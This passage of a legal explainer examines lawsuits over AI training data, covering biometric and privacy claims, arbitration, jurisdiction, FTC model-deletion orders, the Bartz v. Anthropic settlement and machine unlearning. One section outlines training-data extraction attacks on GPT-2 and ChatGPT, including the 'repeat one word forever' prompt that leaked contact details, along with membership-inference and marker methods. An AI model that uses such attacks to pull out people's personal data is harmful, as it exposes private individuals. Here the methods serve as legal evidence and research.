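| Privacy torts | The company intruded in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive | The company used something private, in a way that resembles a traditional intrusion; largely untested | The model made private facts about an identifiable person public |
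| Contract | The company broke a promise about what it would collect | The company broke a promise about how it would use the data | The output broke a promise, such as to keep a secret or credit an author |
| Copyright notices | Copying the work is not enough | The company intentionally removed notices from copies, with reason to know this would help or hide infringement | In the Ninth Circuit, someone removed the notice from an existing copy; generating new text without one is not enough |

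The Illinois biometric act regulates the moment of collection. A company that measures a face without a signed release violates the act and can't fix the violation later. In the Amazon case over virtual try-on products, Justia's *U.S. 7th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* describes a complaint about capturing, storing and using face measurements without notice, consent or a deletion policy. Such a complaint doesn't require anyone to have seen the measurements. Wiretap law is similar, because the violation is complete once an outsider has listened. Most other claims depend on what happened to the information afterwards, or on whether the company behaved offensively.

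People who sue under a consent statute in federal court must still show standing. In *Patel v. Facebook*, two years before *TransUnion*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that making a faceprint without consent is much like the invasions of privacy that the law has traditionally forbidden. A missing retention policy is harder to connect to a traditional injury. This is one reason plaintiffs may prefer Illinois state courts, where they can sue over a violation of the statute without showing any further injury.

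Copyright law has overridden claims of unjust enrichment, which seem a natural fit for training because they concern what the company gained. This happened to the Copilot programmers' claim, and a New York judge ruled the same way in December 2025 on the publisher Ziff Davis's claim against OpenAI, according to the lawyer Barry Sookman. The same judge compared robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away, to a "keep off the grass" sign, and held that OpenAI had not broken into Ziff Davis's websites by ignoring it.

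### Getting personal data out of a model

Plaintiffs who rely on output need evidence that a model can reveal what it learned. Researchers obtain it through extraction attacks, which exploit memorisation. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes one against GPT-2, an early OpenAI model:

1. The researchers had the model generate a very large number of passages.
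2. They looked for passages that the model found surprisingly predictable, for example compared with a smaller model. A random-looking string of digits should be hard to predict unless the model has seen it before.
3. They checked the most suspicious passages against the web and the training data.

Of 1,800 passages they checked, 604 turned out to be memorised. One contained a person's name, email address, phone number and postal address.

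Companies later trained chatbots to answer questions instead of continuing the text they were given, which made such attacks harder. But in 2023 several of the same researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it stop answering normally and produce training text, including real people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. Neither experiment measured how often a current chatbot reveals personal data to an ordinary user.

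Whether a model reproduces a passage depends more on how often the passage is repeated in the training data than on the size of the dataset. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022) found that models trained without duplicate passages produced memorised text about ten times less often. GitHub's study of Copilot fits this pattern, since all the code Copilot repeated had appeared in at least ten files. McMahon's reasoning in *Raw Story* therefore seems incomplete. An article that is one among billions could still be reproduced if hundreds of other sites have copied it.

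Deduplicating training data can reduce how much a model memorises. Filtering the model's output only hides memorised text, and may miss a passage with small changes. Removing phone numbers before training prevents the model from memorising them, but personal details in ordinary prose are harder to recognise, as Scatter Lab discovered.

Lawyers disagree about whether courts should consider the results of an attack on a model. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues in the OpenAI copyright litigation that judges should assess a model by its outputs "under realistic conditions". That makes sense for a newspaper worried about losing readers, since few people would attack a model to avoid a subscription. The argument is weaker for personal data, because someone hiding from a violent former partner has most to fear if that partner is willing to make the effort.

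Even a revealing answer may not prove that the model memorised anything. Many chatbots search the web, so an address in a reply could come from a page the chatbot has just retrieved. The model may also have guessed it. A plaintiff would ideally show that the answer appears with searching switched off and that the same details were in the training data. Only the developer may be able to confirm what was in the training data.

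### Does the model contain the data?

A trained model is a long list of numbers, with no separate file about any particular person. If it nevertheless contains personal data, a developer that distributes the model may also be distributing that data. The harm from ingestion would then continue for as long as the model exists.

European regulators have disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that large language models do not store personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only the statistical relationships between them. On this view, people can demand access to the training data or correction of a chatbot's answers, but have no such rights over the model itself.

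The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data, either directly or by asking the model questions. It said regulators must decide this case by case rather than apply a general rule.

The Board's approach fits the technical evidence better. A compressed photograph, like a model, is a list of numbers, but we say the file contains the picture because a computer can recover it. In the same way, a model seems to contain an address that it reliably reproduces. This doesn't mean the model contains everything it was trained on, because most passages leave only a slight influence that no known attack can turn back into text.

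American judges have described models in incompatible ways and have not had to decide which description is right. McMahon wrote that ChatGPT draws answers from a "repository" of information, which makes it easier to argue that a company still holds someone's data. In the Copilot case, the Ninth Circuit described a program that learns statistical patterns and writes something new, which makes a leak look accidental. The suits over speech models may force a judge to choose, because the plaintiffs say the models themselves contain their voiceprints.

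### Can unseen use wrong someone?

Suppose a developer trains a model on a patient's therapy notes, never shows them to a human, and then deletes them. The model reveals nothing from the notes, and the patient has lost no money or reputation. The patient would never have known about the training without a whistleblower.

The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove argue in *Privacy Harms* (2022) that courts take too narrow a view of such cases. Privacy violations often do a little harm to many people, so judges who consider each person alone may conclude that nothing serious happened. They also argue that proof of harm should matter less when the purpose of a suit is to deter companies from breaking the law. Solove and Woodrow Hartzog turn to AI in *The Great Scrape* (2024), which argues that mass scraping conflicts with basic principles of privacy law, such as telling people what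 will happen to their data and using it only for that purpose. On this view, the patient has lost control over who may use the notes even if they never leak.

The majority in *TransUnion* reasoned that if a broken rule were enough to sue, Congress could let almost anyone sue almost any company, and private lawyers would decide how to enforce public law. Its example was a woman in Hawaii suing over a factory that had polluted land in Maine. The patient's situation is different because the developer used the patient's own notes. Justice Clarence Thomas made a similar distinction in dissent, arguing that breaking a duty owed to a particular person should be enough for that person to sue.

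Loss of control is still a weak basis for damages when it covers every kind of data. People constantly use information about one another without permission, and a historian who reads thousands of old letters to learn how people once wrote has not obviously injured the letter writers' descendants. If a claim treated a restaurant review like a therapy note, judges would have no sensible way to set the amount of damages.

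How the developer got the data seems a better guide to injury than whether the model later reveals it. The therapy patient spoke in confidence, and using the notes for another purpose betrays that confidence even if the model never reveals them. Traditional law already recognises breaches of confidence, so judges could find an injury here without abandoning *TransUnion*. Dinerstein came close to making this argument, but the university had removed his name before sharing the records. Courts would find it harder to reject a claim from a future plaintiff whose name was still in the file.

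## What stops most of these suits before judgment?

Two proposed class actions accused Prisma Labs, the California company behind the photo app Lensa, of violating the Illinois biometric act. Neither got far enough for a judge to decide whether Prisma had violated it. The people who had used the app had agreed to private arbitration. A man who had never used it could not show that his photographs had helped to train the model behind it. Many people with a complaint about training data face one of these obstacles, because those who have dealt with the company have probably accepted its terms and the rest have little evidence of what data it used.

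### Giving up the right to sue as a group

A class waiver is the part of an arbitration clause that bans class actions. For small claims, the waiver matters more than the requirement to arbitrate, because hardly anyone would take a $30 claim to an arbitrator alone. The Federal Arbitration Act generally requires judges to enforce an arbitration clause if the two sides made a valid agreement that covers the dispute.

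Prisma Labs' app Lensa became popular in late 2022 for turning users' photographs into cartoonish or artistic portraits. Five Illinois users alleged that Prisma had collected their face geometry without proper consent. The app's terms banned class actions and required confidential arbitration in Santa Clara County, California. In *Flora v. Prisma Labs, Inc* (2023), Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California enforced the arbitration clause and paused the suit.

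The users argued that the terms were unfair because they could not negotiate them. Breyer replied that they could have opted out by writing to Prisma within 30 days, and that they faced none of the pressure to accept a photo app's terms that an employee might feel with a new employer. The users also pointed out that JAMS, the arbitration provider named in the terms, entitles consumers to a hearing near home. Breyer agreed, but he struck out only the California location and enforced the rest.

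Breyer gave the opt-out more weight than it deserves. To opt out, users would have had to read the terms and write a letter within a month, probably before they had any reason to think Prisma had wronged them.

Users have had more success when a company hid its terms:

- In October 2026 Judge Noël Wise refused to send a suit over subscriptions to the chatbot Grok to arbitration, because the sign-up page did not make the terms noticeable enough, Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026) reports.
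- A Grok user with a privacy claim had won on similar grounds that August, when Grok's owner tried to move the case to Texas, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.
- A dating site could not force arbitration of a face-scan claim because its links to the terms were too inconspicuous, according to MLex's *Judge declines to compel arbitration in Millionaire Match BIPA case* (2024).

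A company can fix this problem for future users by redesigning one screen. The wording of the arbitration clause can also matter. Barnes & Thornburg's *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Arbitration of BIPA Class Action* explains that the video company Vimeo had a valid agreement with a user, but the judge found that one of the agreement's exceptions covered biometric claims.

An arbitration clause generally can't bind people who never agreed to it, such as bystanders or those whose photographs a company scraped.

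### Thousands of arbitrations at once

Arbitration can be expensive for the company that requires it. Under JAMS's consumer rules, a person who starts a case pays $250 and the company pays all other costs, including the arbitrator's fees. The total is small for three claims, but in a mass arbitration, a law firm signs up thousands of clients and files a separate claim for each. The company then owes fees on every claim before anyone considers whether the claims have merit.

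Samsung faced mass arbitration over face scans on its Galaxy phones and tablets. A judge ordered it into 35,000 arbitrations after it refused to pay $4 million in filing fees, according to Biometric Update's *BIPA defendants take their fates out of courts; Samsung can't avoid arbitration*. In February 2024 an Illinois federal court also ordered Samsung to arbitrate 806 claims and pay $311,000 in fees, or about $386 per claim, as Anderson, Bjork and Maatman (2024) report in *Illinois Federal Court Orders Samsung To Defend 806 Individual BIPA Claims*. That July the Seventh Circuit reversed the order for 35,000 arbitrations. It ruled that the claimants had not proved they had arbitration agreements with Samsung, and that the judge had no authority to make the company pay the fees.

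Mass arbitration gives users some bargaining power, but it is a poor replacement for a class action. Like the joined suit over Luda in South Korea, it helps only people who sign up. Arbitration hearings are often confidential, so other users may learn nothing about what the company did with their data.

### Does "improving our services" include training?

If users do reach a judge, the same terms may count as consent. Many privacy policies let a company use data to "improve" its services. No US court appears to have decided whether that phrase covers training a general-purpose AI model.

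In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), a case about browsing data, the Ninth Circuit asked whether a reasonable user reading the company's disclosures would think they were consenting to the practice. Under that test, the phrase "improving our services" probably lets a notetaking company use a misheard word to correct its transcripts. It is much less clear that the phrase lets the company use the meeting to build a chatbot and sell it to other people. South Korea's regulator rejected a similar phrase, "new service development", in the Luda case. A policy that plainly mentions training AI models would be much harder for users to overcome, so vague wording matters most for data collected before companies updated their policies.

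A judge considering a suit over Facebook users' voiceprints said that Meta's terms of use would be "controlling", according to Law360's *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says*.

Vague terms help a company less under the Illinois act, because the act requires a written release. Meta has argued that the act doesn't apply because its terms choose California law. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel rejected that argument in February 2026 in a case about Meta's Messenger apps, much as Judge Illston had in *Delgado*, according to MLex's *Meta loses US summary judgment ruling in Messenger and Messenger Kids case* (2026).

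### The man who could not find his photographs

Tyrone Brantley, the non-user who sued Prisma, had been on Facebook for about 15 years and had nearly 5,000 followers. He believed his pictures were in LAION-5B, the public dataset that Stability AI had used to train Stable Diffusion, the model Lensa ran on. In *Brantley v. Prisma Labs, Inc.*, Judge Jorge Alonso of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the case for lack of standing because Brantley had shown only that his pictures might be in the dataset.

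LAION had taken about 10% of the images available in the Common Crawl web archive, but a person can have many photographs online. If 30 of Brantley's had been in the archive and each had an independent 10% chance of selection, the chance that LAION took at least one would have been about 96%. His main difficulty was that he had not shown that any of his photographs were in the archive.

Plaintiffs may plead facts on "information and belief" when only the defendant can check them. Alonso held that this rule didn't help Brantley because LAION-5B was public and two free websites let people search for their pictures. Prisma said a search for Brantley's name had found nothing, but that is weak evidence because a search by name can easily miss a photograph whose caption omits the name.

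A published dataset helps plaintiffs only if they can find themselves in it. Vance and Janecyk could count their pictures in Diversity in Faces. When the training data is secret, plaintiffs have a better excuse for not knowing whether it includes their data, but companies can still call their claims speculation, as Meta does with the narrators' claims about their recordings.

### Asking the model

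Membership inference, a statistical test of whether an item was in a model's training data, is one possible solution to this problem. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that it could work on commercial prediction services, using data that included hospital discharge records.

The simplest version uses the model's loss, a number that is high when the model predicts something badly. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model has seen the item before. Suppose Ana wants to know whether a developer trained on her forum post:

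1. She measures the model's loss on the post and gets 2.1.
2. She collects 1,000 similar posts that the developer can't have used, and measures the loss on each.
3. Only ten of them score below 2.2, so she makes that the cut-off. The test will wrongly flag about 1 in 100 unseen posts, which is a false-positive rate of 1%.
4. Her own post scores below 2.2, so the test flags it.

This doesn't mean Ana can be 99% sure, because her certainty also depends on how often the test catches posts that the developer did use. For large language models, that rate is usually low.

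*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that the attacks barely beat random guessing in most settings. Such models are trained on a huge amount of text only a few times, so each document leaves little trace. Training text and unseen text also overlap, since a new article may share many phrases with old ones. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tried an attack that needs much more computation because it trains many extra models for comparison. It worked better, but in practical settings it still ranked a training text above an unseen one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

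In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (October 2026) tried the test under nearly ideal conditions. They reran a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training data. They could then compare their model with one trained on the same data without those additions. Of the documents that appeared once in training, the main test identified only 3.8% at a 1% false-positive rate.

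The table applies those rates to 10,000 posts like Ana's. The share of those posts that the developer used is a guess, and Ana would have to guess it too.

| Posts the developer used | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged post was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38 | 90 | 30% |
| 5,000 | 190 | 50 | 79% |
| 9,000 | 342 | 10 | 97% |

The test is convincing only if Ana already has good reason to think the developer used most posts like hers. She also wouldn't have a twin model, and without any model for comparison the attacks did little better than chance. The test worked much better on repeated text. At the same false-positive rate, it caught most papers once the model had been trained on them somewhere between four and eight times.

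### Why a flag is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, arguing that nobody outside the company can know the test's false-positive rate. To estimate it, Ana needs posts that the developer certainly didn't use, so she might choose ones written after it finished collecting data. But newer posts mention newer events, and the model may predict them less well for that reason alone. Her older post would then appear to have been in the training data even if the developer never used it.

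Comparing a published article with the author's unpublished drafts doesn't show that a model trained on the article, because the model could have learned the wording from other websites that quoted it. Banaei and colleagues found a related effect when they trained a model on some scientific papers and left others out. The left-out papers also became easier for the model to predict, and that improvement was nearly twice as large as the extra improvement a paper got from being included.

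Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag unseen items that closely resemble a training example. A defendant could use such errors to discredit the plaintiff's expert in front of a jury. A dishonest developer might also paraphrase texts before training. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) concludes that existing tests depend too heavily on surface wording to be robust against this.

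#### Testing many documents together

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) replies that the tests do work when they combine evidence from many documents. The OLMo experiment supports this. With the twin model for comparison, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. With only an earlier public version of the model, it took 87 pairs.

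This could help someone with a large body of work, such as a newspaper or perhaps a narrator of 200 audiobooks, although these experiments used text rather than speech. It wouldn't help someone who wrote one post about an illness. It also doesn't fully answer Zhang and colleagues, because a plaintiff can't go back and choose at random which documents the developer would use.

#### Planting a marker

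Zhang and colleagues accept as evidence long passages that the model reproduces, and random markers that the owner planted before the developer collected the data. Suppose a website adds a random nine-digit number to each article. After training, the owner checks how highly the model ranks the real number among the billion possibilities. If the model wasn't trained on the number, the chance that it ranks in the top 1,000 is at most one in a million. The owner can calculate this without knowing anything about the training data.

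*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes less conspicuous markers, such as distinctive phrases and patterns in code. In simulations of one configuration, a positive result was 73 times as likely if the model had trained on the marked text as if it hadn't. Markers can't help people whose data a company has already taken, and few people would think to add them to personal data such as family photographs.

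### Getting the records instead

None of the rulings described so far relied on membership inference. Plaintiffs are better off with direct evidence from a published dataset, a model's output or, if they reach discovery, the company's own files.

Discovery can expose the data of people outside a lawsuit. In the copyright litigation that newspapers and others brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The newspapers wanted to see whether ChatGPT had repeated their articles. Enforcing their rights exposed the chats to more strangers, though the users had no part in the dispute.

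California has tried to make some information available without a lawsuit. Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected the data, and whether they include personal information or copyrighted works. Grok's developer, xAI, challenged the law in December 2025, arguing that it would expose trade secrets.

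The law requires only a "high-level summary", so a developer can comply without listing individual photographs. If the developer names a dataset, plaintiffs could have a place to search, and if it admits to using personal information, their claims would be less speculative. But if it says only that the data came from "publicly available websites", the summary would not help someone like Brantley.

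### Companies out of reach

A court also needs personal jurisdiction, which is power over the particular defendant. The company must usually have directed its activities at the state, and the claim must arise from those activities. Lack of personal jurisdiction was Alonso's second reason for dismissing Brantley's case. Prisma advertised nationwide and Lensa had earned $40 million, but Brantley had not identified anything Prisma did specifically to reach people in Illinois. Another Illinois judge permanently dismissed claims against the Canadian company behind Voila AI Artist, an app that turns faces into cartoons, according to Law Street Media's *Biometric Privacy Class Action Against Canadian Wemagine.AI Rejected for Second Time*.

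A California court also took years to decide whether it had jurisdiction over the South Korean internet company Naver. Users of the messaging app LINE and the photo app B612 sued in 2021. They alleged that the companies behind the apps had secretly collected face scans and parts of their messages, according to BFA's *Sydney Ji, et al. v. Naver Corp., et al*. In *Ji v. Naver Corp* (2023), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let them gather evidence about jurisdiction and suggested that 45 days should be enough. Grande (2026), in *Korean Search Giant, Others Escape App Data Privacy Suit*, reports that in April 2026 the judge found no jurisdiction over Naver and other foreign defendants, but let some privacy claims continue against the remaining companies.

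Foreign developers may not be able to count on that result. Epstein Becker Green's *Your Website Travels So Does the Law* explains that in April 2025 the Ninth Circuit allowed Californians to sue the Canadian company Shopify in California over data it had allegedly collected from them. In March 2026 the court revived a data-breach suit against 3Commas, an Estonian software company, according to DLA Piper's *Ninth Circuit Expands Personal Jurisdiction Over Foreign Tech Platforms* (2026). Mealey's *Dismissal Reversed, Remanded On Jurisdiction Grounds In Crypto Data Breach Case* (2026) reports that the majority found 3Commas had deliberately directed its business and data collection at California, though one judge dissented.

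Naver told the court that it never developed or operated either app. A company that collects Californians' data itself would find that harder to argue. But a foreign corporate group can have one company run the app and another train the model. The court may then have jurisdiction over the company that took users' data but not over the one that profited from it.

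## What can a court make a developer do besides pay?

Plaintiffs who get past these obstacles can ask a judge for an injunction. Most successful cases settle, though, so plaintiffs usually get only what the company will accept. Private suits have made companies improve their notices, delete stored data and faceprints, and turn away customers. No private class action appears to have made a developer delete a trained model, although the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has obtained orders requiring this several times.

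### Notices, stored data and customers

Better notice and a chance to opt out are the mildest remedies, and they mostly protect data that a company has not yet used. Facebook agreed in its $650 million settlement to turn face recognition off by default. Google agreed in the suit over private browsing to explain its Incognito mode more prominently, according to Fortune (2024).

Google also agreed to delete billions of stored records. The class got no money from the deal, which still needed the judge's approval at the time. Google said it was only deleting old technical data it had never associated with an individual, which suggests it lost little by deleting the records. In 2022 Facebook agreed to "sequester and delete" data it had allegedly collected by tracking users after they logged out. Morrison Foerster's *Deleting the Data* says such a term seemed unprecedented in private privacy class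 actions. That is slightly too strong, because Facebook's face-recognition settlement had already required the company to delete faceprints.

Deleting stored data prevents a company from training on it again, but does not change the models it has already trained.

Some remedies restrict who can use the technology without changing it. The main example is the ACLU's settlement with Clearview, which bars the company from serving most private customers.

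Faceprints are fairly easy to delete because a company usually stores a separate one for each person. Facebook and Clearview both agreed to delete some, though Clearview could recreate the ones it deleted.

### How the FTC made companies delete models

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. In 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them, and turned it on for everyone. Most users couldn't turn it off until 2019. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would not apply face recognition unless they chose it, and that it had kept photographs it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. Everalbum also used its users' pictures to develop face-recognition software, which it sold to businesses under the name Paravision.

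The FTC finalised a settlement in May 2021. Singer and Goodyear (2021), in *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*, set out what Everalbum had to delete:

- the photographs and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts
- the faceprints of users who had not expressly consented to them
- any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users.

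Earlier FTC settlements had been more lenient. In 2019, for example, the agency let Google and YouTube keep algorithms trained on data they had allegedly collected unlawfully from children. Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, compared the new approach to taking back money a company made by deceiving people.

The order may have harmed the business less than it seems. Everalbum had closed the app in 2020, and Paravision said its current model used none of the app's data. A company that has already trained a replacement can easily give up the old model.

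Everalbum was an early case, but not the first. The law professor Margot Kaminski, writing in Jotwell, lists seven orders from 2019 to 2024, while King and colleagues counted three. The table gives the FTC's allegations as the legal scholar Christina Lee describes them in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025).

| Company | Year | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Collected Facebook users' data deceptively |
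| Everalbum | 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and deletion |
| Weight Watchers | 2022 | Collected data through a children's diet app without parents' consent |
| Edmodo, an education platform | 2023 | Collected schoolchildren's data without parents' consent |
| Ring, a maker of home cameras | 2023 | Gave staff and contractors access to customers' private videos |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2024 | Used face recognition carelessly, so staff wrongly stopped customers |
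| Avast, a software company | 2024 | Collected data unlawfully and passed it to others |

Nearly all these companies agreed to the terms. Cambridge Analytica didn't, but it had already closed and did not contest the order. The cases don't show whether the FTC could force a company to delete its models if the company contested the order.

### Should one bad photograph condemn a model?

The phrase "in whole or in part" in the Everalbum order would require deleting a model no matter how much of its training data was taken unlawfully. Suppose a company trains a face-recognition model on a million photographs, all taken unlawfully. Without them it would have no model. Now suppose another company trains a language model on a billion documents, of which 10,000 (0.001%) were taken unlawfully. It would have to delete its model too, even though the model would probably work just as well without those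 documents.

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, argues that this is a serious flaw. He would have judges consider how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data, how badly the company behaved, how much hardship deletion would cause, and whether a milder remedy would do. Kaminski objects that judges would then have to put a value on the data, when avoiding that is one of the main attractions of model deletion. Her objection is fair, but a judge could tell the two companies above apart without a precise calculation.

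Lee is more worried about those who did nothing wrong, such as hospitals, schools and small firms that may have built products on a model and would lose that model. A wrongdoer that only supplied the data might lose nothing.

The FTC has become less keen on requiring deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photographs to the face-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that the settlement required neither payment nor deletion. On the day the agency announced it, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people saw deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained open. The agency has also set aside its 2024 order against the AI writing company Rytr, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order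 for burdening AI innovation*.

Clarifai deleted the material anyway. It certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photographs, and nine days later it told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them, according to The Star's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that about three million pictures were involved and that nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Public attention, rather than the settlement, seems to have led to the deletion, although models built on pictures from 2014 may have had little commercial value left.

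### Has a private suit ever won model deletion?

Kaminski wrote in September 2025 that model deletion had "only barely entered the picture" in litigation. Lee cites requests for it in several copyright suits against AI developers, and in a suit by a mother who blames a chatbot company for her son's suicide and says it trained its models on his intimate conversations. Texas asked a court to make Meta destroy any algorithm trained on Texans' unlawfully captured biometric data, but accepted a settlement without that term. A class action over Everalbum's use of photographs settled in February 2021, and it is unclear whether the company promised to delete anything.

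Regulators abroad have gone further. In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that predicted whether users would run short of money. Alipay had built the model with data on about 40 million KakaoPay users, who had not properly consented to the transfer. Scatter Lab had promised to destroy Luda's model four years earlier, before any court ruled against the company.

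American judges may be able to order deletion. The Illinois biometric act allows injunctions, and federal copyright law lets a court order the destruction of articles "by means of which" someone can reproduce unlawful copies. Whether a model is such an article could depend on how much of a copyrighted work it can reproduce.

Bargaining is probably a bigger obstacle to deletion. A model may be a developer's most valuable asset, so the company will often pay more to keep it than the class could expect to win at trial. Lawyers whose fee depends on the money recovered have little reason to refuse such an offer. The threat of deletion might still help class members by increasing the settlement.

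### Why it is hard to remove one person

Deleting a whole model because of one person's data seems excessive, so a judge might prefer to order the developer to remove only that data, which is called machine unlearning. If a woman wants a chatbot's developer to remove her home address, for example, the developer first has to find every copy in the training data, including any in other people's posts. It then has two main options.

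#### Training again from the beginning

The developer can delete a person's address from the training data and train a new model, which works because the new model is never trained on the address. But this costs about as much as the original training, and the developer would have to do it again for the next person's request.

A developer can reduce the retraining needed after a deletion request by dividing the data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate small model on each, and combining the models' answers in the product. One request then requires retraining only one small model, or 5% of the work. But if 20 people make requests and their data is scattered at random, the developer would have to retrain about 13 of the 20 on average. The combined system may also work less well, because a large language model benefits from learning from all its data together.

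#### Adjusting the existing model

Approximate unlearning is cheaper. The developer adjusts the model's parameters to make it worse at predicting the address, while training it on other text to preserve its general abilities. It is hard to know whether this worked, because the address isn't stored in one place that somebody can inspect.

To check whether a model has unlearned a person's address, testers can ask for it directly, rephrase the question, or try an extraction attack. They can also use membership inference, which tries to detect whether a document was in the training data. But it misses most documents that appeared only once in training, so those would pass as "forgotten" even without any unlearning. The best check is to compare the adjusted model with one trained without the address, but training that second model is the expense the developer wanted to avoid.

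Data that seems forgotten can also come back, because the adjustment may have suppressed the answer without removing what the model learned. Further training on related text can then bring the answer back, and so can rounding the parameters to make the model smaller. A test on the day of the court's deadline can't rule this out, and if the developer has published the model, other people can make such changes.

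A more practical order might require the developer to block the address in the chatbot's answers immediately and leave it out of the next model. The old model would still contain the address, but developers replace their models often, so the order would give the woman most of the protection she needs, as long as the old model isn't available for anyone to download.

### The $1.5 billion settlement over books

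The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the largest over training material, did not require Anthropic to change or delete any models. Three authors had sued the company in 2024 over millions of books it had downloaded from pirate websites.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup treated the training separately from the way Anthropic had obtained the books. As Sookman (2025), in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*, summarises it, the ruling reached three conclusions:

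- Training Claude on the books was fair use, because the purpose was "exceedingly transformative".
- Buying printed books and scanning them was fair use too, because Anthropic only replaced a paper copy with a digital one.
- Keeping pirated copies in a permanent central library was not fair use.

The last point is narrow because Alsup didn't need to decide whether pirating a book is unlawful even if the company trains on it and discards it at once. He thought it was, but Anthropic had kept pirated books after deciding never to train on them again, as passages quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) show.

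Alsup's ruling left Anthropic exposed to damages on the 482,460 books in the final list. The company would have owed about $362 million at the usual statutory minimum of $750 per book, or $72 billion at the maximum of $150,000 for wilful infringement. The two sides agreed on $1.5 billion that August, or about $3,000 per book.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) records claims for 91.3% of the books. AP (2026) reports that a lawyer for the authors called the settlement the largest known copyright recovery in history.

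The class's lawyers asked for $187.5 million in fees and got about $101.6 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites a calculation that this leaves $3,127 for each claimed book. Many authors will get half of that because they have to split it with their publishers. Several appeals followed, mostly from law firms that wanted a share of the fees. In November the administrator still expected to send out about 70% of each award that month, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

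Anthropic also has to destroy the pirated files, but not its models. One class member asked for the models to be deleted, and others wanted Anthropic to credit its sources or stop training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín ruled that all these requests went beyond the settlement. She noted Anthropic's statement that it had not trained any commercially released model on the two pirated collections the settlement covers. AP, however, describes the settlement as one over pirated books used to train Claude. If Anthropic's statement is correct, deleting Claude would have been a strange remedy for these downloads, because Claude was not trained on them.

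The authors gave up only claims about past copying and training. They can still sue over anything Claude produces, and over anything Anthropic has done with their books since 25 August 2025.

### What this means for personal data

Privacy plaintiffs can use the distinction between acquiring data and training on it. *Bartz* shows that a developer may owe a large sum for how it obtained its material even if the training was lawful. Someone whose call was unlawfully recorded, or whose face was measured without consent, can make a similar argument. Fair use wouldn't defeat that argument, because it is a defence to copyright infringement, not to claims under wiretap or biometric law.

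The authors had a property right, but most people have nothing like it over their personal data. An author can sue over an unauthorised copy without having to show distress or a leak. Nobody owns the fact that they live at a certain address or have a certain illness. The Illinois biometric act comes closest to giving people such a right, and its damages of $1,000 or $5,000 per violation are comparable to the payment for a book.

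The authors were also much easier to find, because the settlement administrator had a list of titles, while the Clearview class had no such list. Notices reached people connected with 99.5% of the titles. But the *Bartz* class covered only books registered with the Copyright Office, so many authors whose books were pirated got nothing.

Anthropic also had a lawful alternative to piracy, since it could buy books and scan them. A developer can't buy strangers' private messages that way, so it has to ask the people who wrote them, which is much slower and lets them refuse.

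An author who mainly wanted payment may be satisfied with $3,000 and the destruction of a pirated file, but that remedy would suit many privacy plaintiffs badly. If a chatbot can repeat someone's address, that person needs the developer to change the chatbot, and destroying the original file wouldn't do that.

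## Have the lawsuits changed how developers train?

Lawsuits over biometric data have changed which products companies offer, mostly in Illinois. There is much less evidence that they have changed what developers train on. But developers keep most of their training data secret, so one could have dropped a source after a lawsuit without outsiders noticing.

A company that wants to avoid being sued can respond in several ways:

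- It can rewrite its terms to mention training and carry on as before.
- It can withdraw a product, or withhold it from some places, and keep the model.
- It can filter personal details out of the training data or the model's answers.
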